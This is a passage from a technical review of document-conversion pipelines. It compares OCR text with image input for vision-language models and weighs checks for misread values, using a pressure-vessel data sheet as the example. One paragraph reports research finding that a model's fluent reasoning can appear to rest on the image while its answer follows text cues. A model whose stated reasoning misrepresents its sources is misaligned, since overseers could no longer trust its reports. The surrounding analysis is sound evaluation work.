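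Agreement of 75% is less impressive than it sounds, because if the model had judged nine claims in ten to be true, a person who approved everything would have agreed with it 90% of the time. OpenAI doesn't report what share of claims the model judged true or what sources the people used. The result therefore shows that human checkers miss errors, but not how many they would catch if they had the right document.

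The DAISY Consortium's testers had the original document and caught the change from "Mae" to "Mac", which someone reading only the converted text would almost certainly have accepted. But they were looking for errors, and a comparison of the texts had shown them where to look. An engineer looking up a wall thickness isn't checking for errors and has no such comparison.

Reviewers who trust an automated system can stop checking it altogether. Kamble and colleagues warn that people in finance increasingly depend on fully automated processes, partly because they trust automation and partly because there is too much data to read. Asadi and colleagues suggest that showing a model's reasoning steps raises that trust further, even though the models they tested produced equally convincing reasoning about images they had never received. Neither group measured how trust changes what reviewers do, so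 their warnings are reasonable but don't estimate the size of the effect.

Reviewers would find it hard to stay attentive because errors are rare. Suppose a converter gets one value in 1,000 wrong, a data sheet has 40 values, and comparing each value with the scan takes five seconds. A reviewer who checks every value would find about one error per 25 sheets, or one every 83 minutes. After a few days of this, most people would start to skim. If a reviewer signs every sheet but opens the scan for only one in five, and notices 90% of the errors there, they catch only 18% of all errors, and the signatures don't show which sheets they checked.

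Checking only the three values that the wall calculation uses takes 15 seconds per sheet instead of 200, so finding one error that affects the calculation takes about 83 minutes instead of 18.5 hours. The reviewer also has to find those values on the sheet, which is slower when the converter gives no page coordinates.

A company could measure its own reviewers by planting errors in sheets whose correct values it knows. One group of engineers would see only the converted text, a second would see the text beside the scan, and a third would write down the value from the scan before seeing the text. Comparing the last two groups would show whether seeing "1.3" first makes people more likely to read a smudged 8 as a 3. The company would count false alarms as well as errors caught. It should keep planted errors nearly as rare as real ones, because reviewers who find a mistake on every other sheet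 will stay more alert than in normal work.

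## Does showing the image to the second model solve the problem?

A downstream model that receives the scan, with or without the converted text, has a chance to detect that the vessel's design pressure is 1.8 MPa, not 1.3. Its success depends on how well it reads images and, if it also has the text, on which source it follows.

### What each design costs and records

| Design | Main cost | What an auditor finds afterwards |
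|---|---|---|
| Text only | Converting every page once | The exact text the model received, to compare with the scan |
| Image only | Processing page images for every question | The scan and the answer, but not what the model read |
| Both | Both of the above | The scan and the text, but not which one the model followed |

Converting a whole archive in advance means paying for pages that nobody asks about. LlamaParse's best configuration costs $0.028 per page, or $280 for 10,000 pages. In *OCR or Not?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) estimated that extracting data from a page cost about $0.006 with GPT-4o, and between $0.001 and $0.05 across the models they priced. At $0.006 per page, a question that requires reading five pages costs 3 cents, so $280 would pay for about 9,300 questions. The models are old and the estimates don't separate images from text, but an archive with few users could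 well be cheaper to run on images.

Shrinking the images saves money but loses detail. *DocVLM* (2025) reports that InternVL2 scored 56.0% on a test of questions about scanned documents when images were limited to 448 by 448 pixels. Adding 64 vectors computed from the page's OCR output raised the score to 86.6%.

### Text and images on the same documents

Shen and colleagues, most of whom work at the software company SAP, had 11 models extract fields from supply-chain and financial documents. Each model worked from images, from the output of SAP's own OCR program, and from both. These are the average F1 scores for six of them:

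| Model (published March 2026) | Image only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.8 | 74.1 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 74.3 | 73.6 | 75.2 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 71.5 | 66.9 | 72.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.2 | 72.8 | 71.6 |
| Pixtral Large | 63.1 | 73.3 | 70.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50.1 | 70.1 | 71.5 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that powerful models may not need OCR. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher overall with images than with text, but only because of the supply-chain documents, where it scored 87.3 with images and 78.4 with text. On the financial documents, it scored 66.4 with images and 69.8 with text. A better prompt later raised its image-only average to 78.9, but that score can't be fairly compared with those of the other two designs, which kept the old prompt.

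Working from images produced the fewest errors overall and less confusion about what the fields meant, probably because the image keeps the layout. But it produced more misread text, the kind of error that changes 1.8 to 1.3.

Small models may still do better with text than with images. *PILAR* (September 2026), which used models such as Qwen3-VL-8B, examined questions that seemed to need a picture and found that the OCR text contained the answer to about 74% of them. Given the right pages, the system scored 18.6 with images alone and 25.7 with images and text together, which was no better than with text alone. In OHRBench, images and converted text had scored almost the same.

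### Searching by picture

Most and colleagues compared visual and OCR-based search on two sets of documents. They assembled the first, DocDeg, from 4,196 reports, memos, slides, handwritten notes and other items in a US Department of Energy archive. Two annotators graded the items' legibility on a scale from digital originals to almost illegible scans. The second set, the DocVQA part of the ViDoRe benchmark released with ColPali, has clean pages.

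For visual search they used ColQwen2, a 7-billion-parameter relative of ColPali. For text search, either Nougat or the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 transcribed the pages, and a 7-billion-parameter model embedded the text. The table shows how often the right document was among the top five results:

| Documents (2025) | ColQwen2, images | Nougat text | Llama 3.2 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocDeg: digital originals | 40.6% | 30.1% | 64.2% |
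| DocDeg: good scans | 35.7% | 43.0% | 65.3% |
| DocDeg: imperfect scans | 30.0% | 40.9% | 61.0% |
| DocDeg: almost illegible | 31.1% | 30.1% | 59.3% |
| ViDoRe DocVQA | 66.7% | 40.6% | 40.6% |

Visual search coped worse with bad scans than search over OCR text did, contrary to what Most and colleagues had expected. ColQwen2's result fell by almost a quarter between the best and worst documents, while the result with Llama's text fell by 8%. The researchers attribute ColQwen2's lead on ViDoRe to its training on that benchmark's pairs of questions and pages. The two sets of OCR text have identical ViDoRe scores to four decimal places on all four measures, which is odd for two different converters and may be a copying error.

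The DocDeg comparison favours text in two ways. First, Llama 3.2 is far larger than ColQwen2. Second, Llama 3.3 wrote the questions. Because it accepts only text, it must have worked from a transcription, so its questions are answerable from text.

The study also used page images only for the search. The language model answered from OCR text, even for the pages that ColQwen2 had found, so the results don't show whether a model given the vessel's sheet as an image would read 1.8 correctly.

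Transcription took about six seconds per document, or seven hours for all of DocDeg, but it only had to be done once. The other time and memory figures are unreliable. The paper gives ColQwen2's search time as 0.043 seconds in one place and 0.001 seconds in another, compared with 0.031 seconds for text. It also reports 9.5 GB of memory per thousand documents for text and 1.38 GB for images, although the text system stores one vector per document and ColQwen2 stores many.

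### Diagrams that people described

The best evidence for replacing a picture with text comes from school mathematics. Croteau and Heffernan, in *Representing Image-Required Mathematics for Intelligent Textbooks*, chose 34 middle-school problems that can't be solved without the diagram. They kept each problem's wording and supplied the diagram in five forms. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 tried every version three times, which makes 1,020 runs:

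| Form of the diagram (June 2026) | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 55.9% | 87.3% |
| Redrawn image | 63.7% | 94.1% |
| Written description | 97.1% | 99.0% |
| SVG code, which lists shapes and coordinates | 91.2% | 100% |
| Python script that draws the diagram | 96.1% | 100% |

Text is therefore not inherently worse than an image for these models. But the research team wrote these descriptions with the expected answers available, rather than using an automatic converter. They kept the answers out of the prompts and checked the descriptions for hints, yet some descriptions still contained part of the solution. One problem asks how many customers to seat at a table, and the description gives the table's side as about 2.5 feet, which a student would have to measure from the figure.

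Croteau and Heffernan acknowledge this and attribute the gains jointly to format and human preparation. A converter built on GPT-5 would have to extract the same facts from images that GPT-5 often misread. The advantage of a written description shrank from 41 percentage points with GPT-5 to 12 with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 solved every graph problem from the original image, but scored only 75% on the four problems that involved reading a scale.

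The SVG result somewhat supports using native design files, since a CAD file also lists shapes and coordinates. But here too, people had rebuilt the diagrams by hand.

### When the model has both

Supplying both the text and the image looks like the safe choice, but a second source can also spoil a correct answer. Suppose a share e of the values in the text is wrong. Seeing the image corrects a wrong value with probability r and spoils a right one with probability h. The error rate with both sources is

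e(1 − r) + (1 − e)h,

which is lower than e only if er is greater than (1 − e)h. If one value in 1,000 is wrong and the image corrects 90% of those, it must spoil fewer than about 9 in 10,000 of the correct values. With a very good converter, even rare misreadings of the image could cancel the benefit.

*The Legal OCR Trust Gap*, written by Mahfouz for ICML 2026, tested the reverse case, in which a model that already has the image is also given text. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, answered 217 items from commercial contracts with and without a PaddleOCR transcript. The transcript raised Qwen's correct answers from 129 to 152, correcting 34 wrong answers and spoiling 11 right ones. It raised InternVL's from 66 to 132, correcting 71 and spoiling 5. If the transcript corrected and spoiled answers at the same rates as it did for Qwen, a model that already got more than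 about 82% right from the image alone would do worse with it.

Mahfouz then altered three characters in the transcripts' numerical clauses. The gains barely changed, with a net loss of one correct answer for Qwen and two for InternVL. These figures don't establish Mahfouz's conclusion that the models treated the altered transcript as authoritative. If the models had copied altered numbers that the answers depended on, accuracy should have fallen. Perhaps few answers depended on the altered characters, or the models took the right number from the image. Measuring how often a model follows a wrong transcript requires counting the answers that contain the altered number, which accuracy gains don't show.

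Transcripts caused other problems. On scanned forms, a correct transcript lowered accuracy by 5.2 points across the two models, while a scrambled one had no effect. On Korean criminal cases, adding a Korean transcript cut the share of Korean script in Qwen's output from 84% to 33%, because the model began writing English summaries.

Mahfouz traced the language switch to four attention heads in the first two layers of Qwen's language component. Attention heads determine how much each token draws on the others. Disabling these four raised the share of Korean script by 30 points in a test of 30 pairs, while disabling four random heads lowered it. Removing the transcript as well made 19 more of 30 answers correct and made no correct answer wrong, but that changes two things at once. The fix didn't work on InternVL. It also concerns the choice of language, so it doesn't explain why a model might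 copy a wrong number.

In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) measured how often models followed a written report over a chart when the two conflicted. They paired each of 229 charts with a report that supported a different answer, told the models that the sources conflicted and asked for a single answer. In August 2026, with the chart slightly blurred, GPT-5.6-Luna followed the report in 3.5% of the answers that matched one of the sources, and Gemini-3.5-Flash did so in 14.4%. With more blur, both followed the report much more often.

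Relying on the text when the image is unclear makes sense if the two come from independent sources, but in a document pipeline the text is converted from the same scan. A smudge that makes the downstream model rely on the text also makes the converter more likely to have misread the page, and a converted value such as 1.3 looks just as clear however bad the scan was.

The preference for the image may also be weaker for print than for charts. When Ghosh and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Luna one arithmetic problem as a clean picture and a different one as typed text, it answered the typed problem 60% to 66% of the time. The two problems were unrelated, so the test measured which one the model answered, not which source it would use if the image and text gave different readings of the same number.

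For the vessel, the best response to a conflict is to report it so that an engineer opens the scan. Ghosh and colleagues didn't test whether models do this. Catapang (2026) tested whether four open models declined to answer in *When Image and Text Disagree*. Qwen3-VL-4B declined in 31.7% of conflicts, while Gemma-3n-E2B gave an answer that neither source supported in 51.9%. Accuracy was 17 to 46 percentage points lower when the sources conflicted than when they agreed, although in some cases both sources were wrong.

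### Attention to the image over many turns

In a longer chain, each agent can receive the image along with what earlier agents wrote about it. *Visual Multi-Agent System* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of attention that LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave to image tokens in such chains. It fell from 0.165 in the first turn to 0.099 in the tenth and 0.063 in the twentieth, while the share for instructions, which include the earlier agents' text, rose.

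The image's share of attention may have fallen partly because the text grows with every turn. Attention shares add up to 1, so the image's share could shrink even if the model used the image as much as before. More worryingly, accuracy without a remedy started to fall at around five turns, and after 20 it was lower than a single agent's.

Yu and colleagues' remedy, ViF, passes some image tokens from agent to agent alongside the text. It selects tokens whose attention peaks once, in the model's middle layers. These seem to carry much of the useful visual information. Removing a quarter of them in those layers cut the score on an object-recognition test from 85.2 to 52.9, while removing a quarter of a random selection cut it only to 78.9.

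A small network f then processes the selected tokens R together with the agent's instructions I:

R′ = f(R ⊕ I)[:n].

Here ⊕ joins the two lists, and [:n] keeps the first n outputs, one for each selected token. This step adapts the tokens to the task. The next agent receives them between its own image tokens and its instructions. ViF also shifts some attention in the middle layers from instructions and little-used image tokens to the rest of the image.

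Average scores across eight benchmarks rose modestly, by 2.4% to 3.8% on six models of about 7 billion parameters and by up to 4.4% on models of up to 34 billion. All of these models are now old. ViF also increased LLaVA-NeXT-7B's response time by 8% to 13%. The main benchmarks test general image understanding and whether models describe objects that aren't in the image, so the results provide little evidence about accuracy on digits in a data sheet.

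ViF is also of limited use in a document pipeline. It needs access to the model's internals, which commercial services don't usually give, and it assumes that every agent still receives the image. The tokens it passes on are lists of numbers that an auditor can't read.

### Misreadings without a record

A model that sees the image directly can still misread it. GPT-5.6 Sol got almost half the answers wrong on LED-BENCH even though it was given the drawings themselves. *Reading or Guessing?* tested five open VLMs on Ancient Greek and Arabic print with altered characters, and all five transcribed the text less faithfully than either of the two traditional OCR systems.

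Handwriting is even harder. *Seeing Justice Clearly* (2025) compared two ways to translate handwritten Marathi legal documents. When OCR transcribed the text first, its errors carried over into the translation. Human reviewers judged the translations that models made directly from the image too imprecise for legal work.

If a model misreads the vessel's pressure directly from the scan, the calculated wall thickness is still 2.36 mm, but the log may not contain the misread value of 1.3. An investigator might then have to work backwards from the thickness to find the error. Asking the model to transcribe the page afterwards may not help. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B could transcribe pictures of text almost perfectly, yet models used a passage differently when it was given as a picture rather than as typed text.

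The model's written reasoning is an imperfect record too. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues studied 18 models in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026). They found that long, fluent reasoning can appear to be based on the image when the answer follows cues in the text. A line such as "the sheet shows 1.3 MPa" therefore doesn't prove that the model took the figure from the sheet.

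The pipeline can keep a better record if the model only reads the values and an ordinary program does the calculation. The model writes down the pressure, diameter and steel grade with their positions on the page, and the program uses exactly those values. The model is again converting the image into an intermediate representation, but now it has been given the question and has only three values to read.

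### A fair comparison on current models

The comparisons so far used older or smaller models, and several changed more than the form of the input. A fair test would use one leading model as both converter and downstream model, at the same image resolution, and always give it the right page so that search doesn't affect the results. The model would answer the same questions about specific values from four inputs: human-checked text, its own converted text, the image, and the image with the converted text.

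The results with checked text show how many errors remain when the reading is perfect. Comparing the results for the converted text and the image shows whether removing the handoff helps. The tester can calculate r and h from the combined-input results if they record whether each answer matches the page, the converted text or neither, and whether the model reported a conflict.

Conversion errors are rare, so a random sample of sheets would contain too few to estimate r. The tester could run the converter over a large archive, collect about 300 genuine errors and count how many the image corrects. That would estimate r to within about six percentage points. Showing with 95% confidence that h is below 9 in 10,000 would take about 3,300 independent correct values with none spoiled.

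The test should include poor scans, where Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that a model will rely on the text. It should also be repeated with a downstream model from another company, which may not misread the same digits as the converter. If answers from the image are nearly as accurate as answers from checked text, a company could keep the converted text for search and let the model answer from the image.

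## Which checks catch errors in text, numbers and tables?

A converter or the downstream model reads the pressure printed on the vessel's data sheet and outputs it as a number for another program. A check can accept that number or flag it, ideally before any later step uses it. A check that flags everything lets no errors through but saves no work, so the share of values it accepts also matters. This share is called coverage, and it means little without the error rate among those values.

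Many checks produce a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. Researchers often evaluate these checks by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### Reading the same value several times

A converter that is unsure of a digit may read it differently if the image shifts slightly. Gong, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausibility to Verifiability*, describe a system from March that uses this. It starts with a crop containing one word and makes four more versions by moving, recropping or rescaling it a little. The same model reads all five. The system discards any reading too long to fit the ink in the crop, and it declines to answer if fewer than three readings remain or if no single reading is the most common.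 Otherwise, it accepts the most common reading if

q ≥ τ and Δ ≤ 0.4.

Here q is the share of the remaining readings that match the most common reading, and Δ is the average number of edits between the readings and the most common one, as a fraction of their length. The threshold τ is 0.5 by default and 0.9 at the strictest setting.

These are the results at the default setting on two sets of word images:

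| Model (March 2026) | Test set | Coverage | CER, one reading, all words | CER, accepted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Phi3 | IIIT5K | 89.5% | 110.5% | 8.4% |
| Gemma3 4B | IIIT5K | 94.9% | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| GLM-OCR | IIIT5K | 95.7% | 6.3% | 4.0% |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | ICDAR 2013 | 89.0% | 147.4% | 9.3% |
| Gemma3 4B | ICDAR 2013 | 93.0% | 20.1% | 3.7% |
| GLM-OCR | ICDAR 2013 | 96.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% |

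LLaVA-Phi3's error rate exceeds 100% because it sometimes wrote far more text than the image contained. Most of its improvement came from removing the extra text. On IIIT5K, its error rate fell to 11.2% with the length limit but no agreement requirement, and to 8.4% with both. For GLM-OCR, the agreement requirement only lowered the error rate from 4.5% to 4.0%. A misread digit doesn't change a number's length, so only the agreement requirement could catch it.

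The default setting is also too lenient for numbers. Suppose three readings of the vessel's pressure give 1.3 and two give 1.8. Then q is 0.6. Each 1.8 differs from 1.3 in one character out of three, so Δ is (2 × 1/3)/5, or about 0.13. With the default setting, the system accepts 1.3. The strictest setting requires all five readings to agree, so the system would decline. That setting cut coverage on IIIT5K to 90.5% for GLM-OCR and 67.7% for LLaVA-Phi3.

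Five readings took 4.5 times as long as one. They also can't expose an error the model makes every time, which Gong and colleagues call "stable-but-wrong". Such errors seem to be common. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues at the Singapore bank OCBC had two models extract fields from invoices and order forms five times each, without altering the images. Agreement among the five runs predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.73, because the models often repeated the same wrong value.

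### A second reader

A different program may not repeat the first one's mistakes. If software accepts a value only when two readers agree, the chance that a wrong value gets through is

e × d × c,

where e is the first reader's error rate, d is the chance that the second reader also misreads a value the first has misread, and c is the chance that both then give the same wrong value.

Suppose two readers each get 1% of values wrong, and an error passes the check only when both give the same wrong value. If their errors are independent and one in ten double errors match, one value in 100,000 passes wrongly (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1). If the second reader instead repeats half of the first one's errors, one value in 200 does (0.01 × 0.5). Across 750 data sheets with 40 values each, the independent readers would have less than a one-in-three chance of letting any wrong value through, while the similar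 readers would let through about 150.

A low rate of disagreement between two readers may only mean that they share mistakes. The similar readers would disagree on about 1% of values, compared with 2% for the independent pair, so they would send less work to people and look better in daily use.

Measured values of c are well above one in ten. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on HELM, a collection of language-model tests. When both models in a pair were wrong, they typically gave the same answer about 60% of the time. Pairs from the same company agreed only about two points more often, so using another company's model adds little independence. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Multiple-choice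 questions offer few wrong answers, so c should be lower for a number that a converter can misread in many ways.

*When VLMs Trust Context* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) gives more direct evidence from 781 generated images of scenes with misspelt signs, such as "dolphiin" beside a dolphin. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave exactly the same reading for 474 of them, and 18 of those readings were wrong. In 16 cases, all three had restored the normal spelling. If each model had made this error at its own observed rate but independently of the others, all three would have done so in only about three cases. Requiring a fourth model, Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking, to agree removed none of the 18 errors but rejected 165 correct readings, which raised the error rate among accepted readings from 3.8% to 5.8%.

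Cheng and colleagues designed the images to push every model towards the same mistake, so their test is close to a worst case. A data sheet could also lead several models to the same mistake if they have learned which pressures are common.

A second reader is more useful if it works differently from the first. On real scans of old Greek and Arabic editions, *Reading or Guessing?* found VLM errors that traditional OCR didn't make, including endless repetition and text in the wrong script. But traditional OCR makes ordinary mistakes more often, so pairing it with a VLM produces more disagreements for people to resolve.

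The same model can also provide a different reading if it sees less of the page. When Cheng and colleagues gave models only the area around the sign, GPT-5.2 restored the normal spelling in 5.6% of cases instead of 29.6%, and Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking in 7.6% instead of 44.4%. Rereading a table cell without the rest of the sheet should likewise make the model rely less on what it expects to see, but it won't help if the digit itself is unclear.

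Agreement among unlike readers can work very well. Guan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, used four differently built programs to convert pictures of molecules from chemistry journals into text. The number of programs that agreed predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.916 on 263 images:

| Programs that must agree (August 2026) | Coverage | Accepted readings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
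| At least two of four | 81.7% | 88.8% |
| At least three of four | 52.1% | 98.5% |
| All four | 22.4% | 98.3% |

Requiring all four programs to agree cut coverage by more than half without reducing errors. Guan and colleagues also found that agreement is better for deciding which readings to accept than for correcting them. When no reading could be declined, the four programs' joint answer was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 70.7% for the best single program. In the Colombian test, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%.

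### Source links

A source link stores a value's coordinates on the page. If an engineer selects the vessel's pressure in the converted text, software can crop that part of the scan and show it beside the number. The crop should include the row's label and the unit, because with the number alone the engineer could confirm that 2.34 is on the page but not that it is the test pressure.

A converter can locate a cell correctly and still misread its contents. The box around the design-pressure cell is equally accurate whether the converter wrote 1.8 or 1.3, so a person or program still has to read what is inside it.

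An unrelated paper also titled *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each value two confidence scores, one for the value and one for its location. Gemini 3 Flash extracts the values, and a small VLM then draws a box around the source of each. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box covers at least 40% of their combined area. After training, the small model found 85.2% of locations on familiar kinds of documents but only 58.6% and 69.9% on two unfamiliar kinds. Searching the page's OCR text for the value found 56.5% on the familiar kinds and 68.6% and 66.5% on the unfamiliar ones.

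Searching the text for an extracted value takes little effort, but it fails when the value is written differently from the printed one, such as 1.8 MPa for a printed 18 bar. It can also miss conversion errors if the searched text came from the same converter as the value. If the converter misread 1.8 as 1.3, a search for 1.3 will find a match.

The link becomes a check when a different program rereads the crop. Harikrishnan and colleagues compared each value with the OCR text inside its box. This raised the AUROC for values from 0.793 to 0.906 with the trained locator, but only from 0.730 to 0.773 with an untrained locator, which often boxed the wrong place.

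An unusual location can also be a sign that a value is wrong. Jin and colleagues measure the distance from each value to the nearest label and compare it with the distances in similar past documents. This can flag a value taken from the wrong part of an invoice. But the method ignores the label's wording, so a value from the next row of a table may look correctly placed. The distance is also of little use for layouts the system has never seen.

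### Arithmetic and domain rules

Rules test whether values make sense together. A range check catches a pressure that is wrong by a factor of a million, and a unit check catches a pressure given in millimetres. Neither catches an incorrect reading of 1.3 MPa, but the company's rule linking the test pressure to the design pressure would.

Checking weights against their total is useful but can miss errors that cancel. Suppose the sheet lists a shell of 480 kg, heads of 130 kg and supports of 60 kg, for a total of 670 kg. If the converter misreads 480 as 430 and 130 as 180, the weights still add up to 670 kg. Two independent misreadings will rarely cancel like this. Misassociation is more dangerous, because swapping the weights of the shell and heads never changes the total.

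A check digit is stronger because its only purpose is to expose copying errors, but measurements such as pressures and diameters don't have one. To check an international bank account number (IBAN), software moves the first four characters to the end, replaces letters with numbers and divides the result by 97, which must leave a remainder of 1. Misreading one digit changes the number by between 1 and 9 times a power of ten, which is never a multiple of 97, so the test catches every such error. About 1 in 97 randomly garbled numbers would still pass.

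Rules take almost no computing to run, but someone has to write them, and each works only where values are related. On Jin and colleagues' documents, the rules added little because the wrong values were well formed and no field had a check digit. A failed rule doesn't show which value is wrong, or whether the mistake was already on the page. Software should therefore send the values back for comparison with the scan instead of changing them until the rule passes.

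### Drawing the output again

Another check turns the converted text back into a picture and compares this with the original, which covers the whole output, including its layout. Guan and colleagues tried it on their 263 molecules, using standard software to draw each predicted structure. The similarity between the pictures separated correct readings from wrong ones little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.547. Even with the best possible threshold, chosen using the right answers, the check kept only 20.5 correct readings per 100 images, compared with 74.5 if every reading had been accepted.

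Journals draw the same molecule with different fonts, spacing and line styles, and those differences hid the ones that mattered. Tests on computer-generated images can conceal this problem because the redrawn picture resembles an original made in the same way. Guan and colleagues didn't test whether aligning the pictures and matching their line widths would help, so the result applies to their method but not necessarily to other kinds of redrawing.

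A redrawn data sheet would probably have the same weakness. A 3 and an 8 differ by a few pixels, while a change of font affects every character. Redrawing seems more useful for showing a person that a row is missing or a merged cell has split.

Guan and colleagues also had each program read the redrawn picture of its own answer. This check did better, with AUROCs from 0.566 to 0.808. However, the program that reproduced its own answer most often, in 92.2% of cases, had the lowest AUROC. If a converter has written 1.3, a clean picture of that text will also contain 1.3, so reading it back correctly doesn't show that the scan contained 1.3.

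### Filtering with a language model

A language model can review the converter's output and block anything suspicious. In *Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models* (ACL 2026), Hwang, Heo and colleagues tested models on their benchmark of 2,671 pairs of original and damaged document images. When the evidence was missing or damaged, every model invented content and reported it as if it had read it. Numbers were worse affected than words. Filtering with a language model reduced users' exposure to invented content by 36% on average and by 88% at best.

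The filter cuts invented content by 36% on average, which leaves nearly two-thirds of it. That reduction is also hard to judge without knowing how much correct output the filter blocks.

Hwang and colleagues trace the invented content largely to errors in the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns the image into numbers. Text generation can then amplify these errors. A filter that checks only the finished text, like any reviewer without the scan, can't detect a wrong but plausible value such as 1.3. The filter also requires at least one extra model call per output.

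### How well confidence predicts errors

A model's stated confidence is a poor check for errors. In Jin and colleagues' tests, it had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.74, and models gave some wrong values a confidence of 90% or more.

The probabilities that a model assigns to its output tokens can be much more informative than its stated confidence. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports AUROCs of up to 0.99 for token probability, while the same model's stated confidence did no better than chance. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026) scored each field by its least probable token and got AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.97. The lowest probability is a sensible score for a number such as 1.3, because the converter may assign a high probability to the "1." and a low one to the last digit.

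The land-record system passed pages on which every field scored at least 0.99. Of the 2,702 pages it passed, 19 (0.7%) were wrong. It sent 97.2% of all wrong pages to full review. But on a second task, only 0.6% of pages had owner details that reached 0.99, so people had to review nearly every page.

These good results don't carry over to every model and task. *Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether confidence could be used to decide when Qwen2.5-VL-7B should withhold an answer about text in images and videos. Decisions based on token probability were right 67% of the time on average, and those based on the model's stated confidence were right 60% of the time. Small classifiers that use the model's internal states improved on the best alternative by 7.6% on average, but they require access to those states.

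Combining several signals is more reliable than using any one of them. Jin and colleagues computed a single score from 34 measurements, including image sharpness, position on the page, and agreement with OCR and with a second model. The score reached AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.997. With errors limited to 10% of accepted fields, the system could approve 49% to 72% of fields without review, compared with 0.1% to 7.0% using the models' stated confidence. A 10% error rate is far too high for a data sheet, however, and with a 5% limit the share it could approve fell to between 28% and 68%.

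*Beyond Logprobs* (2026) reports an even better result, 99.1% accuracy at 80% coverage, compared with 73.3% for all fields. Those numbers can't describe the same values. If only 73.3% of the values are right, even a perfect filter that accepts 80% of them can reach only 91.6% accuracy (73.3/80). The system may have corrected some values, or the figures may come from different sets of fields.

A threshold also requires calibration, which means that values with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Each model needs its own threshold. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) found that on one chart benchmark, the share of answers safe to automate was 94.4% for the best model but 1.0% when five models shared a threshold. A score can also work poorly on new document types. In Harikrishnan and colleagues' test, the AUROC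 of the location score was only 0.641 on one unfamiliar set of forms. Retraining the score on about 120 labelled fields from those forms raised it to 0.905.

### Choosing fields for human review

The last column of this table gives each check's chance of exposing the vessel's misread pressure:

| Check | Best at catching | Main blind spot | Extra cost | Would it flag 1.3 for 1.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
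| Repeated reading | Unstable readings, runaway text | Errors that recur every time | About 4.5 times the reading time for five views | Only if the readings differ |
| Second reader | Errors peculiar to one program | Shared errors | A second conversion, plus disagreements to resolve | Yes, unless it makes the same mistake |
| Source link with rereading | Wrong digits, wrong labels | Wrong boxes, unclear print | Finding the box, then a person's or program's time | Yes, if the second reading is right |
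| Arithmetic and domain rules | Impossible or conflicting values | Unrelated values, swaps within a total | Writing the rules | Only through a related value, such as the test pressure |
| Redrawing | Possibly missing rows and broken layout | Small errors hidden by differences in style | Drawing and comparing | Unlikely |
| Language-model filter | Implausible content | Plausible errors | At least one model call | Unlikely from text alone |
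| Token probability | Readings the converter was unsure of | Confident errors | Almost none, if the service provides it | Only if the converter was unsure |

None of these checks is reliable enough to replace a person for every field, and people can't check everything carefully. The choice depends on the harm an error would do as well as on how likely it is. Let p be the chance that a value is wrong after the automatic checks, w the cost of using it, a the chance that a reviewer notices the error, and k the cost of looking. Review is worthwhile when

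p > k/(aw).

Suppose an engineer paid $60 an hour takes five seconds to compare a value with its crop, at a cost of about 8 cents, and notices 90% of errors. If a wrong design pressure would cost $10,000 in steel and rework, review pays whenever the chance of an error is above about 1 in 108,000. Even the optimistic double-reading figure of 1 in 100,000 is slightly higher than that, so a person should check every design pressure. If a wrong fax number would cost $5, review pays only when the chance of an error is above about 1 in 54, so confidence scores are useful for fields like this.

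Confidence scores are much less useful for the design pressure. A company that calibrates its scores on a few thousand labelled values can't tell an error rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000. It should therefore pick the fields where an error would have the most serious consequences and have people check them, however confident the converter is. For the wall calculation, these are the pressure, diameter and steel grade. For other documents, the company can start from the errors that *ParseBench-2* classes as critical.

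The remaining fields can go to review when readers disagree, a rule fails or a calibrated score falls below the field's threshold. Reviewers should also check a random sample of accepted values to find errors that every check missed. The sample provides new labels for recalibration, but it has to be large to show that errors are rare. Finding no errors in 300 sampled values shows with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%.

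## Which checks catch errors in drawings and circuits?

Software can simulate a circuit from a netlist, but not from a paragraph or a parts list. If a converter misreads a circuit diagram badly enough, the circuit's equations have no solution, which reveals the error. Software can also search the graph of a process plant for a pump with no outlet. These checks take little computation, but they miss the many misreadings that still produce a workable design.

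### Running the netlist

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVSR*, built a system that looks at a picture of a circuit and derives a formula for its behaviour. A VLM first decides whether the picture shows a circuit or a block diagram of a control system, then lists the types of component it sees. Software looks up the syntax rules for those types only, and the VLM uses them to write a netlist or, for a block diagram, a list of blocks and connections. The result then goes through four checks in order:

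1. **Syntax:** a parser checks that every line is well formed and that each component has the attributes it needs.
2. **Inputs and outputs:** a circuit must have a ground and a valid independent source, and a block diagram must name its input and output.
3. **Solvability:** a solver looks for faults such as shorted sources and nodes with no path to ground, and checks that the equations have a unique solution. In a block diagram, a path must lead from the input to the output.
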